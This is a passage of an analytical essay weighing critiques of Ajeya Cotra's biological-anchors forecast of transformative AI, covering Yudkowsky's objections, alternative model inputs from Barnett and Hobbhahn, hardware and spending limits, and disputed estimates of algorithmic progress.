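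Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that her definition doesn't hold knowledge fixed in this way. She imagines giving a team the size of AlphaGo's an almost unlimited budget and two to five years, and asks how much computation their best plan would use. The team could invent some of what it lacked. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier by using significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more. Her reply answers part of the test, since a well-funded team in 2006 might have worked out how to train deep networks by 2011. But her definition also makes the halving rate very hard to check, because we can't observe what such a team would have done.

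### Should compute come first?

In the top-voted comment, Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2012 paper on evolution with Bostrom, defended the attention to hardware. He treats AI progress as the product of computation, human research effort and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, and he cites several attempts to separate their contributions in which hardware had the larger share. More computation also contributes indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments. Because computation is the factor forecasters can graph and also the biggest source of change, he thinks it should have "pride of place" in a forecast.

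Vanessa Kosoy objected that holding research effort constant is different from holding algorithms constant. The search method in old chess programs could not match AlphaGo with any sensible amount of extra computation, and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, could not match GPT-3 with any amount. Mark Xu replied that more computation improves each algorithm within a certain range, after which returns diminish steeply. He argued that new algorithms mostly extend this range, so much of the resulting improvement is due to hardware. Kosoy pointed out that this assumes researchers find a suitable algorithm soon after the computation becomes available. It also assumes that one smooth relation between computation and performance holds across very different algorithms, which she found suspicious.

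In chess, whether hardware or software progress matters more depends on the standard of play one chooses. Paul Christiano reported a comparison between the program that won the 1995 world computer championship and a modern one. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less spending on computation, and modern hardware with well over 1,000 times less, so hardware matters more by that measure. Software matters more if the goal is the standard of play reached in 2015, because the old programs basically cannot reach it however much computation they get.

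If Shulman is right that knowledge tends to follow hardware, that would justify extrapolating computation, but it wouldn't show how much computation human-level AI needs. Someone could accept his whole argument and put the requirement at 10^28 FLOP or at 10^45. Kosoy thought Xu's model gave some support to using biology as an upper limit, but none to Cotra's neural network anchors. If current algorithms run into diminishing returns, their successors may need a completely different amount of computation for a network of a given size.

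### The 20-watt comparison

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers have been able to supply that much power to a computer since the first computers, and nobody uses that fact to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky asks why matching the brain's computation should predict the date any better than matching its power use. If forecasters can argue from comparable use of a resource, they should be able to use either one.

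Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers will differ greatly in how they use computation, just as they do in how they use energy. People can see the difference in energy use because they know that neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors. They don't know how a brain turns computation into thought, or how the first human-level AI will do it, and he sees no reason to expect the two to need the same amount of computation.

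Yudkowsky describes one likely difference between brains and chips. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps when it recognises an object. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slower parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind that uses less computation than a brain.

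Yudkowsky's other evidence for this is weaker. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation, and takes this as a sign that its software is inefficient too. One commenter replied that the minimum is unrealistic for any computation that has to be fast and reliable, and that cells copy DNA fairly close to a realistic limit. Another pointed out that a brain's energy efficiency is separate from how cleverly it uses its computation. The 20-watt comparison also counts against Yudkowsky's inference, since it is supposed to show that energy is a poor guide to computation.

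In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky lists the conditions under which he would take an analysis based on watts seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as its useful power consumption rose, start handling vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption. Power would also have to be the best measure available. He thinks computation meets these conditions but power does not. He also expects scientists to come closer to the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

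This reply shows why the two resources are not interchangeable. More computation has gone with better performance in a way that more watts alone have not. But that trend doesn't show how much computation human-level ability requires. To estimate that, the forecaster needs the comparison with animals, which is the weakest evidence on the list. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander wondered what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives an opposite example. He tells the Moravec of 1988 that if brain-like amounts of computation were enough, supercomputers should already be doing better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

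Alexander gives his own version of the 20-watt argument. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space, and notices that the Moon already does. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, the scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across, and ships double in length every 18 years. The scientist concludes that ships will reach the Moon's size, and therefore travel through space, in 2052. Alexander admits he chose the numbers to match Cotra's date.

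He also suggests that computation differs from length because enough of it can replace knowledge. A programmer who knew nothing about Go strategy could, in principle, search every possible game, and one who knew nothing about minds could rerun evolution. The Victorian scientist could answer that a long enough ship, stood on its end, would let people climb into space. So it matters how much of the resource is needed to make up for ignorance. No one could build a ship that long, but evolution produced minds without any understanding, and by Cotra's estimate developers might be able to afford that much computation this century. The 20-watt comparison is therefore a stronger objection to the anchors based on a single brain than to the one based on evolution.

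### Many estimates of the wrong quantity

Cotra used six starting points and gave each a wide range, but Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't help. He illustrates why with a joke law about the IQ needed to destroy the world. A forecaster could estimate that IQ in three ways and the IQ of the cleverest people in five, put wide intervals around all the estimates, and combine them. The forecast would be no better, because none of the methods has any connection with the real threshold. Combining estimates can reduce the errors that differ between them but cannot remove an error they share. In Yudkowsky's view, all six of Cotra's estimates share the assumption that engineers can use a quantity from biology to work out how much compute they will need.

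A wide enough range will probably contain the right answer, whatever method produced it. Suppose biology is irrelevant and the compute requirement is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude between 10^20 and 10^60 FLOP. Cotra's combined distribution, from 10^24 to 10^50, covers 26 of those 40 orders of magnitude, so it has a 65% chance of containing the requirement. Any other range of the same width within those limits would have the same chance. Finding the requirement inside Cotra's range would therefore be weak evidence for her method. The evidence would be stronger if the requirement fell in a region to which she gave much more probability than an ignorant forecaster would have.

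Yudkowsky gives her little credit for listing the ways she could be wrong. He suspects that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations makes readers trust it more. He would discard the model entirely so that it cannot influence anyone's thinking, and accept that good information about timing may not come until two years before human-level AI arrives, if at all.

This argument depends on the anchors being irrelevant, which the width of the range can't establish. If the amount of computation the brain does is even loosely related to the amount human-level AI needs, a wide range around it is a fair way to express that weak connection.

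### Do the errors run in one direction?

Yudkowsky also argues that biological estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Around 2006, he recalls, somebody online estimated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he thought the figure was ridiculously large even then, although he had not foreseen the success of gradient descent, which developers now use to train networks. He reasoned that only people with no idea how to design a mind would plan to rerun evolution, so anyone who learned more would find a method that needed less computation.

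He expects the same to happen to Cotra's estimates. People rarely lose technical knowledge, and old methods stay available when new ones appear, so the compute needed by the most efficient known method can only fall. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to look for ways to use less compute. He gave mixture-of-experts, in which developers train a network in smaller pieces, as a possible example, although he did not expect that technique to succeed.

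For readers who insist on using biology, he suggests a scale with evolution at one end and a single brain at the other. In 1960, breeding programs until clever ones appeared was perhaps the least compute-intensive way to get a mind out of an unlimited computer, and it would have taken about 10^43 operations. By 2021 gradient descent had moved the figure about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, to about 10^33 FLOP, and he expects further knowledge to move it closer still. That figure is within two orders of magnitude of the median of Cotra's combined distribution. Her unadjusted estimate of the computation one brain does during childhood is 10^24 FLOP, so the requirement could fall by another nine orders of magnitude.

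Cotra's model already includes a falling compute requirement, and the two rates are closer than the argument suggests. In Yudkowsky's example, the requirement falls by ten orders of magnitude in 61 years, halving about every 1.8 years. At Cotra's rate, it would fall by six to nine orders of magnitude in that time. Yudkowsky's numbers are only illustrative, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that they disagree less about the average pace of the decline than about how steady it is. Her model has the requirement falling smoothly, while he expects occasional changes of method that upset the whole calculation. At her rate, better algorithms would take 60 to 90 years to cover the remaining nine orders of magnitude, whereas one change of method could cover several at once.

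Daniel Kokotajlo took roughly this view in the comments. He guessed that ordinary progress is slower than Cotra assumes and that rare breakthroughs more than make up for it, which makes total progress hard to predict. Karnofsky was more cautious about breakthroughs and would not bet that human-level AI in the coming decades will run on software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

The argument that knowledge only lowers compute requirements has a gap. The actual compute needed by the most efficient known method can't rise, but an estimate of it can, because researchers may discover that a method they were counting on doesn't work. Moravec's estimate went wrong in this way. He assumed that engineers with enough hardware to run a brain would soon work out how to program it, and he did not allow for the compute needed for training. If someone in 1988 had told him that engineers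 always find more efficient methods than nature's, he would have wrongly moved his forecast of 2010 earlier. "OpenPhil" makes this point in the dialogue, and Yudkowsky admits that it has some weight.

### Uninformative and too high

Yudkowsky says that Cotra's estimate gives no information about the date and also that it is predictably too late. In the best objection in the dialogue, "OpenPhil" asks how both can be true. If her method would work with roughly the estimated compute, her forecast is a soft upper bound and probably too late. If it would not, nobody can say in advance that the forecast is too late, because whatever does work might need more compute.

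Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and revises his position. He now makes two separate claims:

- The biological estimates, taken on their own terms, say very little about when human-level AI will arrive.
- His own model of AI progress suggests that Cotra's dates are too late.

A method can tell us nothing about the date of human-level AI and still produce a forecast that other evidence shows is wrong. Yudkowsky still makes both criticisms of Open Philanthropy's timelines. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he says he believes the timelines were bad and calls those beliefs "invalidly arrived-at".

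After this revision, however, the second claim needs support from his own model, and he says little about what that model contains. He declines to name a median year because he thinks putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse, and admits only that his behaviour implies a date well before 2050. The argument from accumulating knowledge cannot support the claim on its own, because it shows only that a working method will need fewer resources over time, and he thinks scaling up current networks probably would not work.

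The evolution estimate is harder for Yudkowsky to dismiss. He can reasonably say that evolution used far more computation than engineers will need, but that still makes the figure informative as an upper limit. Karnofsky found it hard to see how 10^43 operations could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He did not object to rejecting the figure as a median. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that the limit is too high to affect forecasts. The reply was that, in Cotra's model, the evolution anchor alone implies roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Calling that anchor uninformative is therefore too strong, unless the missing environment or luck makes the true requirement enormously higher.

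### Does self-doubt mean a later date?

Humbali has a different argument, which doesn't depend on biology. Yudkowsky expects human-level AI sooner than Cotra does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. Humbali says that if Yudkowsky admits he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely, which would push his median later. In the limit, Humbali argues, he should move towards maximum entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a forecast spreads its probability. When N outcomes are equally likely, entropy equals log2(N) bits.

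Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Someone might reach it by reasoning that people have existed for at least 50,000 years without building human-level AI, so it will probably take about that long again. This forecast has far more entropy than Cotra's, but it implies about a 99% probability that nobody will build human-level AI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident.

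The table compares three simple forecasts, each of which gives every year in its range the same probability.

| Range of the forecast | Median wait | Entropy over years | Chance within 30 years | Entropy of "within 30 years or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 20 years | 10 years | 4.3 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| Next 60 years | 30 years | 5.9 bits | 50% | 1 bit |
| Next 100,000 years | 50,000 years | 16.6 bits | 0.03% | 0.004 bits |

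The last forecast is by far the least certain when measured year by year, but it gives almost no chance that human-level AI will arrive within 30 years. Entropy depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, and being unsure is no reason to divide them into years. Humbali concludes that a median of about 30 years is as uncertain as anybody could realistically be, but to get there he switches to the measure in the last column without saying so, using a 30-year cutoff he chose himself.

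Extra entropy can also move the median earlier. One commenter noted that a forecaster could take probability from Cotra's peak around 2050 and give it to earlier years. Suppose a forecast gives the next five decades probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Its median is 25 years away and its entropy is 2.12 bits. Moving 20 percentage points from the third decade to the first raises the entropy to 2.25 bits and reduces the median to 20 years.

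Yudkowsky had invited readers to refute Humbali for themselves, and several of their answers explain what self-doubt does require. A probability distribution already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, a point that one commenter credited to Adele Lopez. Remembering that one might be wrong is therefore no reason to change it. Finding an actual mistake is a reason, and the forecaster should then go back to what they would have believed without the mistaken step. In symbols,

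P(date) = w × P(date, if my model is sound) + (1 − w) × P(date, if it is not)

where w is the probability that the model is sound. Lowering w moves the forecast towards the second distribution, which could be earlier or later, wider or narrower. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2035 because of a trend in some data, then begins to doubt the data. If she would otherwise have said 2060, her forecast should move later. If she would otherwise have said 2030, it should move earlier.

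Choosing the second distribution takes judgement. One commenter suggested that forecasters who worry about having missed the right hypothesis should ask what the missing hypotheses probably have in common. Undiscovered training methods would mostly bring the date forward, and unforeseen obstacles would push it back. Humbali instead wants everyone to fall back on Cotra's 2050, because people he respects hold similar views. Yudkowsky has examined that forecast and thinks its reasoning is wrong, so he has no reason to treat it as the neutral starting point.

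Yudkowsky goes further and says that reading Cotra's report did not change his estimate at all. Humbali's argument fails, but that doesn't justify making no change. If Yudkowsky thought there was even a 10% chance that Cotra's method is informative, he should give her distribution some weight in his forecast, although his median might hardly move. People who reject her model also need another basis for their forecasts. Yudkowsky accepts that his plans and actions imply probabilities of some kind, but he calls them intuitive and does not expect them to be very good.

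## The case that the range narrows the forecast only slightly

A forecaster can accept Cotra's method, including its use of biology, and still learn little about when human-level AI will arrive. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, reached this conclusion in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). He called her report the most useful and comprehensive he had seen on the subject, but after reading it he still thought, as he had before 2020, that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

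### Growth rates entered as single guesses

Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution 26 orders of magnitude wide. To turn it into dates, she used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. She described these guesses as much more tentative than her work on the anchors, and gave readers a spreadsheet to try their own. But the main forecast, with its median of 2052, shows only when developers could afford the computation if all three guesses were correct. Barnett argues that a forecast allowing for errors in these guesses would be much wider.

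He agrees that the report is a useful reply to people such as the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI was centuries away. But few of the people he had talked to gave such long forecasts much weight in the first place.

Barnett also thought Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, although one analysis found that it had taken about 3.5 years to halve over the previous decade. She gave more weight to the older, faster trend because it had lasted longer and held through more than one change of hardware technology. She also cited a technical adviser's remark that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement over its predecessor. Barnett found both reasons weak. He saw about a 20% chance of a lasting return to faster progress, and so about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

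Over 50 years, prices fall by a factor of a million at Cotra's rate and about 20,000 at the slower one. But in her model, the slower rate would delay the median by only about four years and the date for evolution's 10^41 FLOP by about seven. Barnett's objection therefore depends more on the combined uncertainty of the three inputs than on this correction to one of them.

He has a stronger point against Karnofsky's claim that the world will probably have "extremely plentiful compute" by the end of the century. That claim depends on fast growth continuing for decades, and under Cotra's conservative assumptions, developers are still not very close to being able to rerun evolution by 2100. But the probability of transformative AI by then is still at least 50% under those assumptions, because most of the anchors need far less computation than evolution used.

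### How much the growth rate adds

The waiting time T is the gap between R and C, divided by the growth rate g, so an error in the requirement or in the growth rate becomes an error in the date. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the requirement in orders of magnitude, and σ_g the standard deviation of the growth rate. If the errors are small and independent, then

Var(T) ≈ σ_R²/g² + (R − C)²σ_g²/g⁴

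where Var(T) is the variance of the waiting time, or the square of its standard deviation. The contribution of the growth rate increases with the square of the gap, because a wrong rate does more damage the longer it has to run.

Suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, σ_R is 3, g is 0.56 and σ_g is 0.2. The central estimate of the wait is about 21 years. Uncertainty about the requirement alone gives a standard deviation of 3/0.56, or about 5 years. Uncertainty about growth alone gives 12 × 0.2/0.56², or about 8 years. Together they give about 9 years, because their variances add.

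Growth therefore matters more than the requirement whenever

(R − C) × σ_g/g > σ_R

In the example, the left side is about 4.3 and the right side is 3. With the same uncertainties, growth would matter less than the requirement if the gap were under about 8 orders of magnitude. It would also matter less if g were 1.03, because the left side would then be 2.3.

The formula is rough when σ_g is more than a third of g. Growth one standard deviation slower than expected adds 12 years to the wait, but growth one standard deviation faster shortens it by less than 6. A normal distribution for g would also include a small chance of no growth, which would make the true variance of the waiting time infinite.

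Calculating without the approximation avoids this problem. The table uses the same gap and the same uncertainty about the requirement. The growth rate varies by about 35% around 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so it can never reach zero.

| What is uncertain | Range holding 90% of the probability | Chance of a wait under 10 years | Chance of a wait over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement only | 13 to 30 years | 2% | Under 0.1% |
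| Growth only | 12 to 38 years | 1% | 4% |
| Both | 10 to 42 years | 5% | 6% |

The last row partly supports Barnett. Adding uncertainty about growth makes the range almost twice as wide, but its top is still only about four times its bottom, compared with ten times in the forecast he started with. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that he needs another assumption to get back to 100 years, such as a substantial chance that growth slows sharply.

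A commenter replied to Barnett that making Cotra's distribution more uncertain thickens the early tail as well as the late one, so his argument should increase the probability of transformative AI by 2030. In the table's example, the chance of a wait under 10 years rises from 2% to 5%. Barnett had concluded that a corrected forecast would be both more uncertain and later. The point about single guesses is no reason to expect a delay, so only his view that hardware progress will be slow supports a later forecast.

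### The same anchors with other inputs

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn kept the framework of Cotra's model and tried to change as few inputs as possible. He gave an aggressive version, a best guess, and a personal forecast that allows for wars, pandemics and other disruptions the model leaves out.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version | Hobbhahn's personal forecast |
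|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's computing speed compared with the brain's | 10 times | About a third | A tenth | About 0.6 times |
| 10% probability by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 | 2028 |
| 50% probability by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
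| 75% probability by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Hobbhahn made the changes partly because he thought a machine might need less computing speed than a brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times more. He reasoned that a brain has to learn with little data and energy and cannot split its learning across thousands of copies, limits that machines do not share. He also thought Cotra had missed the gains from specialised chips and the software written for them, and from AI that helps with AI research. He cut the weights of the evolution and genome anchors from 10% each to 3% and 1% respectively.

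The change in computing speed has a larger effect than it appears from the table, because a slower model in Cotra's neural network formula also has fewer parameters and needs fewer training examples. Reducing the speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude, from ten times the brain's to a third of the brain's, lowers the total compute requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude.

Hobbhahn considered even his own version overconfident, because it still used fixed values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. He thought these inputs should be distributions that change over time, so he widened his personal forecast by judgement. His dates also refer to when developers could afford to train a transformative model. He guessed that building one and seeing its economic effects could take up to four more years.

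Only one of Hobbhahn's disagreements with Cotra made his forecast later: like Barnett, he expected hardware to improve more slowly than she did. He later decided that this was probably wrong. The slow trend came from measuring chips on 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use lower precision on circuits designed for it. Once he counted those, he found that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips. By December 2023, he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier. Hobbhahn's reversal counts against Barnett's hardware forecast but supports Barnett's broader point, since both had studied the same trend carefully and misjudged how fast the price of the relevant computing power was falling.

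These inputs can also move the date much later. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, but not the compute requirement. Putting their predictions into Cotra's model, while keeping her distribution for the compute requirement, moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Their spending figures were clearly too low. The median forecaster expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million, only about twice one estimate of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 in 2022.

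Kokotajlo objected that the exercise left out the most important input, the requirement distribution. When he kept Cotra's growth inputs and replaced only her requirement distribution with one he found reasonable, he got a median of about 2030. This result fits the inequality above. Growth rates matter less if the gap is small, although very slow growth in spending would still delay Kokotajlo's forecast noticeably. For someone who accepts Cotra's requirement, the choice of growth inputs can shift the forecast by 40 years.

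### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger nostalgebraist made the harsher criticism that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the elaborate work on anchors adds little.

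Running the model with different amounts of hardware progress shows how much its forecast depends on that input. If computers never improve, the model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If they become roughly a thousand times more cost-effective, the chance is 52%, and with all the improvement Cotra forecast, it is 78%. Unlimited free computation would raise it only to 88%. The model therefore depends heavily on hardware progress, which accounts for more than half of the 78%, but it does more than restate Moore's law, because higher spending and better algorithms produce the rest without any hardware progress.

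These numbers support a milder version of the criticism. Each factor of ten in hardware adds about six percentage points to the forecast probability, whether it comes early or late, because Cotra's combined distribution is so wide that it behaves much like a flat one. Between the ends of the range, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the growth inputs.

Alexander replies that Moore's law is one of many background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that the model is useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. The comparison with a meteor is weak because a forecaster can safely ignore meteors, but many people who know the chip industry expect progress to slow within the century. Alexander also thinks developers are on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down, in which case its eventual end makes little difference. This reply is better,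 at least for early dates, but it depends on the compute requirement being in the lower part of Cotra's range.

Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that Cotra had done very little research on algorithmic progress and based her forecast of it on one paper about image recognition. Alexander considers this the more important criticism, because algorithmic progress turned out to be the input she got most wrong.

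### How long can fast growth last?

Dividing the orders of magnitude still needed by the yearly growth rate gives the right number of years only if that rate holds. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for six years and by 0.1 a year after that. A system that needs six more orders of magnitude arrives in six years. One that needs 20 arrives 140 years later, because the last 14 come at the slower rate. If growth had stayed at the faster rate, the gap would have been 14 years.

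A slowdown also changes the shape of the forecast. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the next 23 orders of magnitude of compute, each year of the fast period adds about 4.3 percentage points, for a total of 26% after six years. After that, each year adds less than half a point, and the total doesn't reach 50% until about 61 years from the start. This forecaster should think that human-level AI will probably come either quite soon or much later, which a median of 61 years describes badly.

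The recent growth in training computation looks hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Alexander, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. These figures combine data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of what AI companies plan for the next few years, so they are little help in forecasting the 2030s or later. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, cheaper hardware supplies a factor of only 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.7 has to come from higher spending and longer training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because one that took years would finish with outdated chips and methods.

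Spending has a limit too. For the United States, Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is about $300 billion. If spending starts at her figure of $1 billion in 2025 and grows 2.7-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling around 2031, about ten years earlier than in her model. Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP would delay that by just over two years. The starting figure is an assumption and the ceiling is a judgement, but no plausible change to either would let spending keep growing at this rate into the 2040s.

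#### The price of a chip factory

A commenter who works in the semiconductor industry, though not on this question, pointed Barnett's readers to a slower limit. The cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubles about every four years, according to Rock's law, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, when the world's annual output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of the world's annual output by the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080.

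These dates are sensitive to the assumed trend in factory costs. The commenter also cited a consultancy's figures for 2001 to 2014, which imply that these costs double only every 5.5 years. At that rate, a factory wouldn't cost the world's whole output until after 2100. But if the steady fall in the price of computation has depended on ever more expensive factories, that fall would have to slow about sixfold for factories' share of the economy to stay constant. A price that now halves every 3.5 years would then take about 20 years to halve.

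Another commenter replied that expensive factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and manufacturers could build smaller factories if money ran short. The first commenter doubted this would work well, because manufacturers already choose the factory size that gives the most output per dollar, and some of the equipment has no smaller version. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold 42 of its most advanced chip-printing machines in 2021 at about €150 million each. These machines make the light they need by using a laser to turn droplets of tin into plasma, and a weaker laser would not produce that light.

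Stacking transistors in layers would not obviously avoid the problem, because each layer needs its own passes through the machines. More layers take more machine time, and each pass is another chance to ruin the chip. The argument is a reason to take forecasts that assume constant growth less seriously when they predict late dates than when they predict early ones. It does not establish when cheap computation will end, and other technologies may take over.

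### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress could make up for slower growth in computation, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress was worth about a threefold increase in computation each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about six, with a range of 1 to 50, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, put it at 16 to 60.

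The table combines each estimated rate with 3.6-fold annual growth in computation and shows how long effective compute would take to rise by 12 orders of magnitude if both rates stayed constant.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithmic progress | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 17 to 19 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 12 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 6 times (1 to 50) | 9 (5 to 22) |
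| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 5 to 7 |

Epoch AI's range alone allows anything from 5 to 22 years. Barnett's view now has more support than it did in 2022, because even after five more years of data, the experts' estimates of this input span a wider range than Cotra's own guesses.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer who is catching up can learn from published methods and train on text that a stronger model produced. Nobody can do that for a capability that no system has reached, so the compute needed to build the first human-level system may fall more slowly. Models that reason at length before they answer complicate the comparison further, because their training compute leaves out part of the compute the capability requires.

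Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models can also mislead because developers do not choose their algorithms at random. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, an analyst will credit some of the algorithms' benefit to the computation and underestimate algorithmic progress. If the best algorithms appear mostly in small models that use little computation, the analyst will overestimate it.

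Adding up known improvements gives a much lower total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts, the technique Yudkowsky had mentioned, with a two- or threefold gain in efficiency. Five other changes to the design and training of language models together add less than 1.5-fold, and the author allows another factor of two for tricks that earlier work had missed. The combined gain is at most ninefold, or two years of progress at threefold a year. The list leaves out better data and the methods that let models handle long texts, which may have produced larger gains.

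Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a laboratory that studies trends in computing, offer a partial explanation for the confusion. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes their work, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, to innovations that help more as models get bigger. Suppose developers adopt one such method and invent nothing else, but train a larger model every year. Efficiency would seem to improve every year when compared with the old method, even though it had not improved at all relative to the new one. The measured rate therefore depends on the analyst's choice of baseline algorithm. Small models have also gained far less than earlier estimates implied.

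If this is right, algorithmic progress and growth in computation are not independent. When each contributes a standard deviation of 0.14 to the growth rate, the combined standard deviation is about 0.2 if they vary independently and 0.28 if they rise and fall together. In the earlier example, moving together would raise the uncertainty due to growth alone from about 8 years to about 11.

A slowdown would be worse if algorithmic progress depends on rapid scaling. Once spending reaches its ceiling, cheaper hardware and economic growth together add only about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year to the largest training run. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and a remaining gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 10 years to close. If algorithmic progress stops because developers can no longer scale up quickly, the same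 gap takes about 45 years.

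## Whether six estimates are six independent pieces of evidence

Whether six estimates of a compute requirement are stronger evidence than one depends on how they are related. If they measure the same quantity with independent errors, as when six surveyors measure a field, their average will probably be better than most of the individual measurements. But if they are competing answers, as when six witnesses each name a different culprit, they can't be averaged, and we can only judge how likely each is to be right.

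### Measurements and rival hypotheses

When n measurements of one quantity have independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging four such measurements, each uncertain by three orders of magnitude, therefore reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Estimates of the brain's computing speed come fairly close to this situation. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) describes using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts to estimate one quantity, although his energy method gives only an upper limit.

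Cotra does something different with her anchors. Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes the smallest sufficient amount of computation, so she treats the anchors as rival hypotheses. If R is the base-10 logarithm of the requirement, its variance in a mixture of this kind is

Var(R) = average variance within the anchors + variance between their centres

More careful work on each anchor can reduce the variance within it, but the variance between anchors remains until some evidence favours one over another. Even if every anchor were perfectly precise, the medians and weights of Cotra's six anchors would give a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about six years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

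Her result is a weighted average of probabilities, not of amounts of computation. The weighted average of the six medians in FLOP is about 10^40, because the evolution anchor is so large that the others barely affect the average.

Taking the smallest sufficient amount of compute also makes the hypotheses mutually exclusive. Training on short tasks and training on long ones might both work, but only one can require the least compute. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about a review of the draft, suggested an alternative: give each route its own distribution of dates, then take the earliest date if any route would be enough. The result would then depend heavily on whether the routes are independent. Six routes that each have a 30% chance of success by some year give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, but only a 30% chance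 if they all succeed or fail together. Cotra avoids this problem by directly estimating how likely each anchor is to be the one that works with the least compute.

But the hypotheses are less separate than her weights suggest. She offers two readings of the genome anchor. One is that researchers might soon design a network as compact as the genome, which she doubts. The other, which she finds more plausible, is that the genome's size might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks. On the second reading, the genome is evidence about the horizon in the neural network anchors rather than an alternative to them.

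The lifetime anchor overlaps with the neural network anchors too. Cotra thought the most plausible way for it to be right was if a much smaller model, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, could learn from examples lasting one to ten seconds. That scenario uses her neural network formula with smaller inputs. She also set the evolution anchor partly by comparing it with the long-horizon anchor. Lowering it from 10^41 FLOP by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed strange to her because the evolution anchor is supposed to represent a less efficient way of searching.

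### Inputs that several anchors share

Epoch AI points out that the neural network anchors do not really correspond to any biological process. They estimate the compute needed to train a model as good as the human brain, so they depend heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. The table shows how each anchor changes with that estimate.

| Anchor | Uses the scaling law for training data | Increase if the brain's speed is ten times higher | Delay if the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s |
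|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | No | 10 times | 9 to 11 years |
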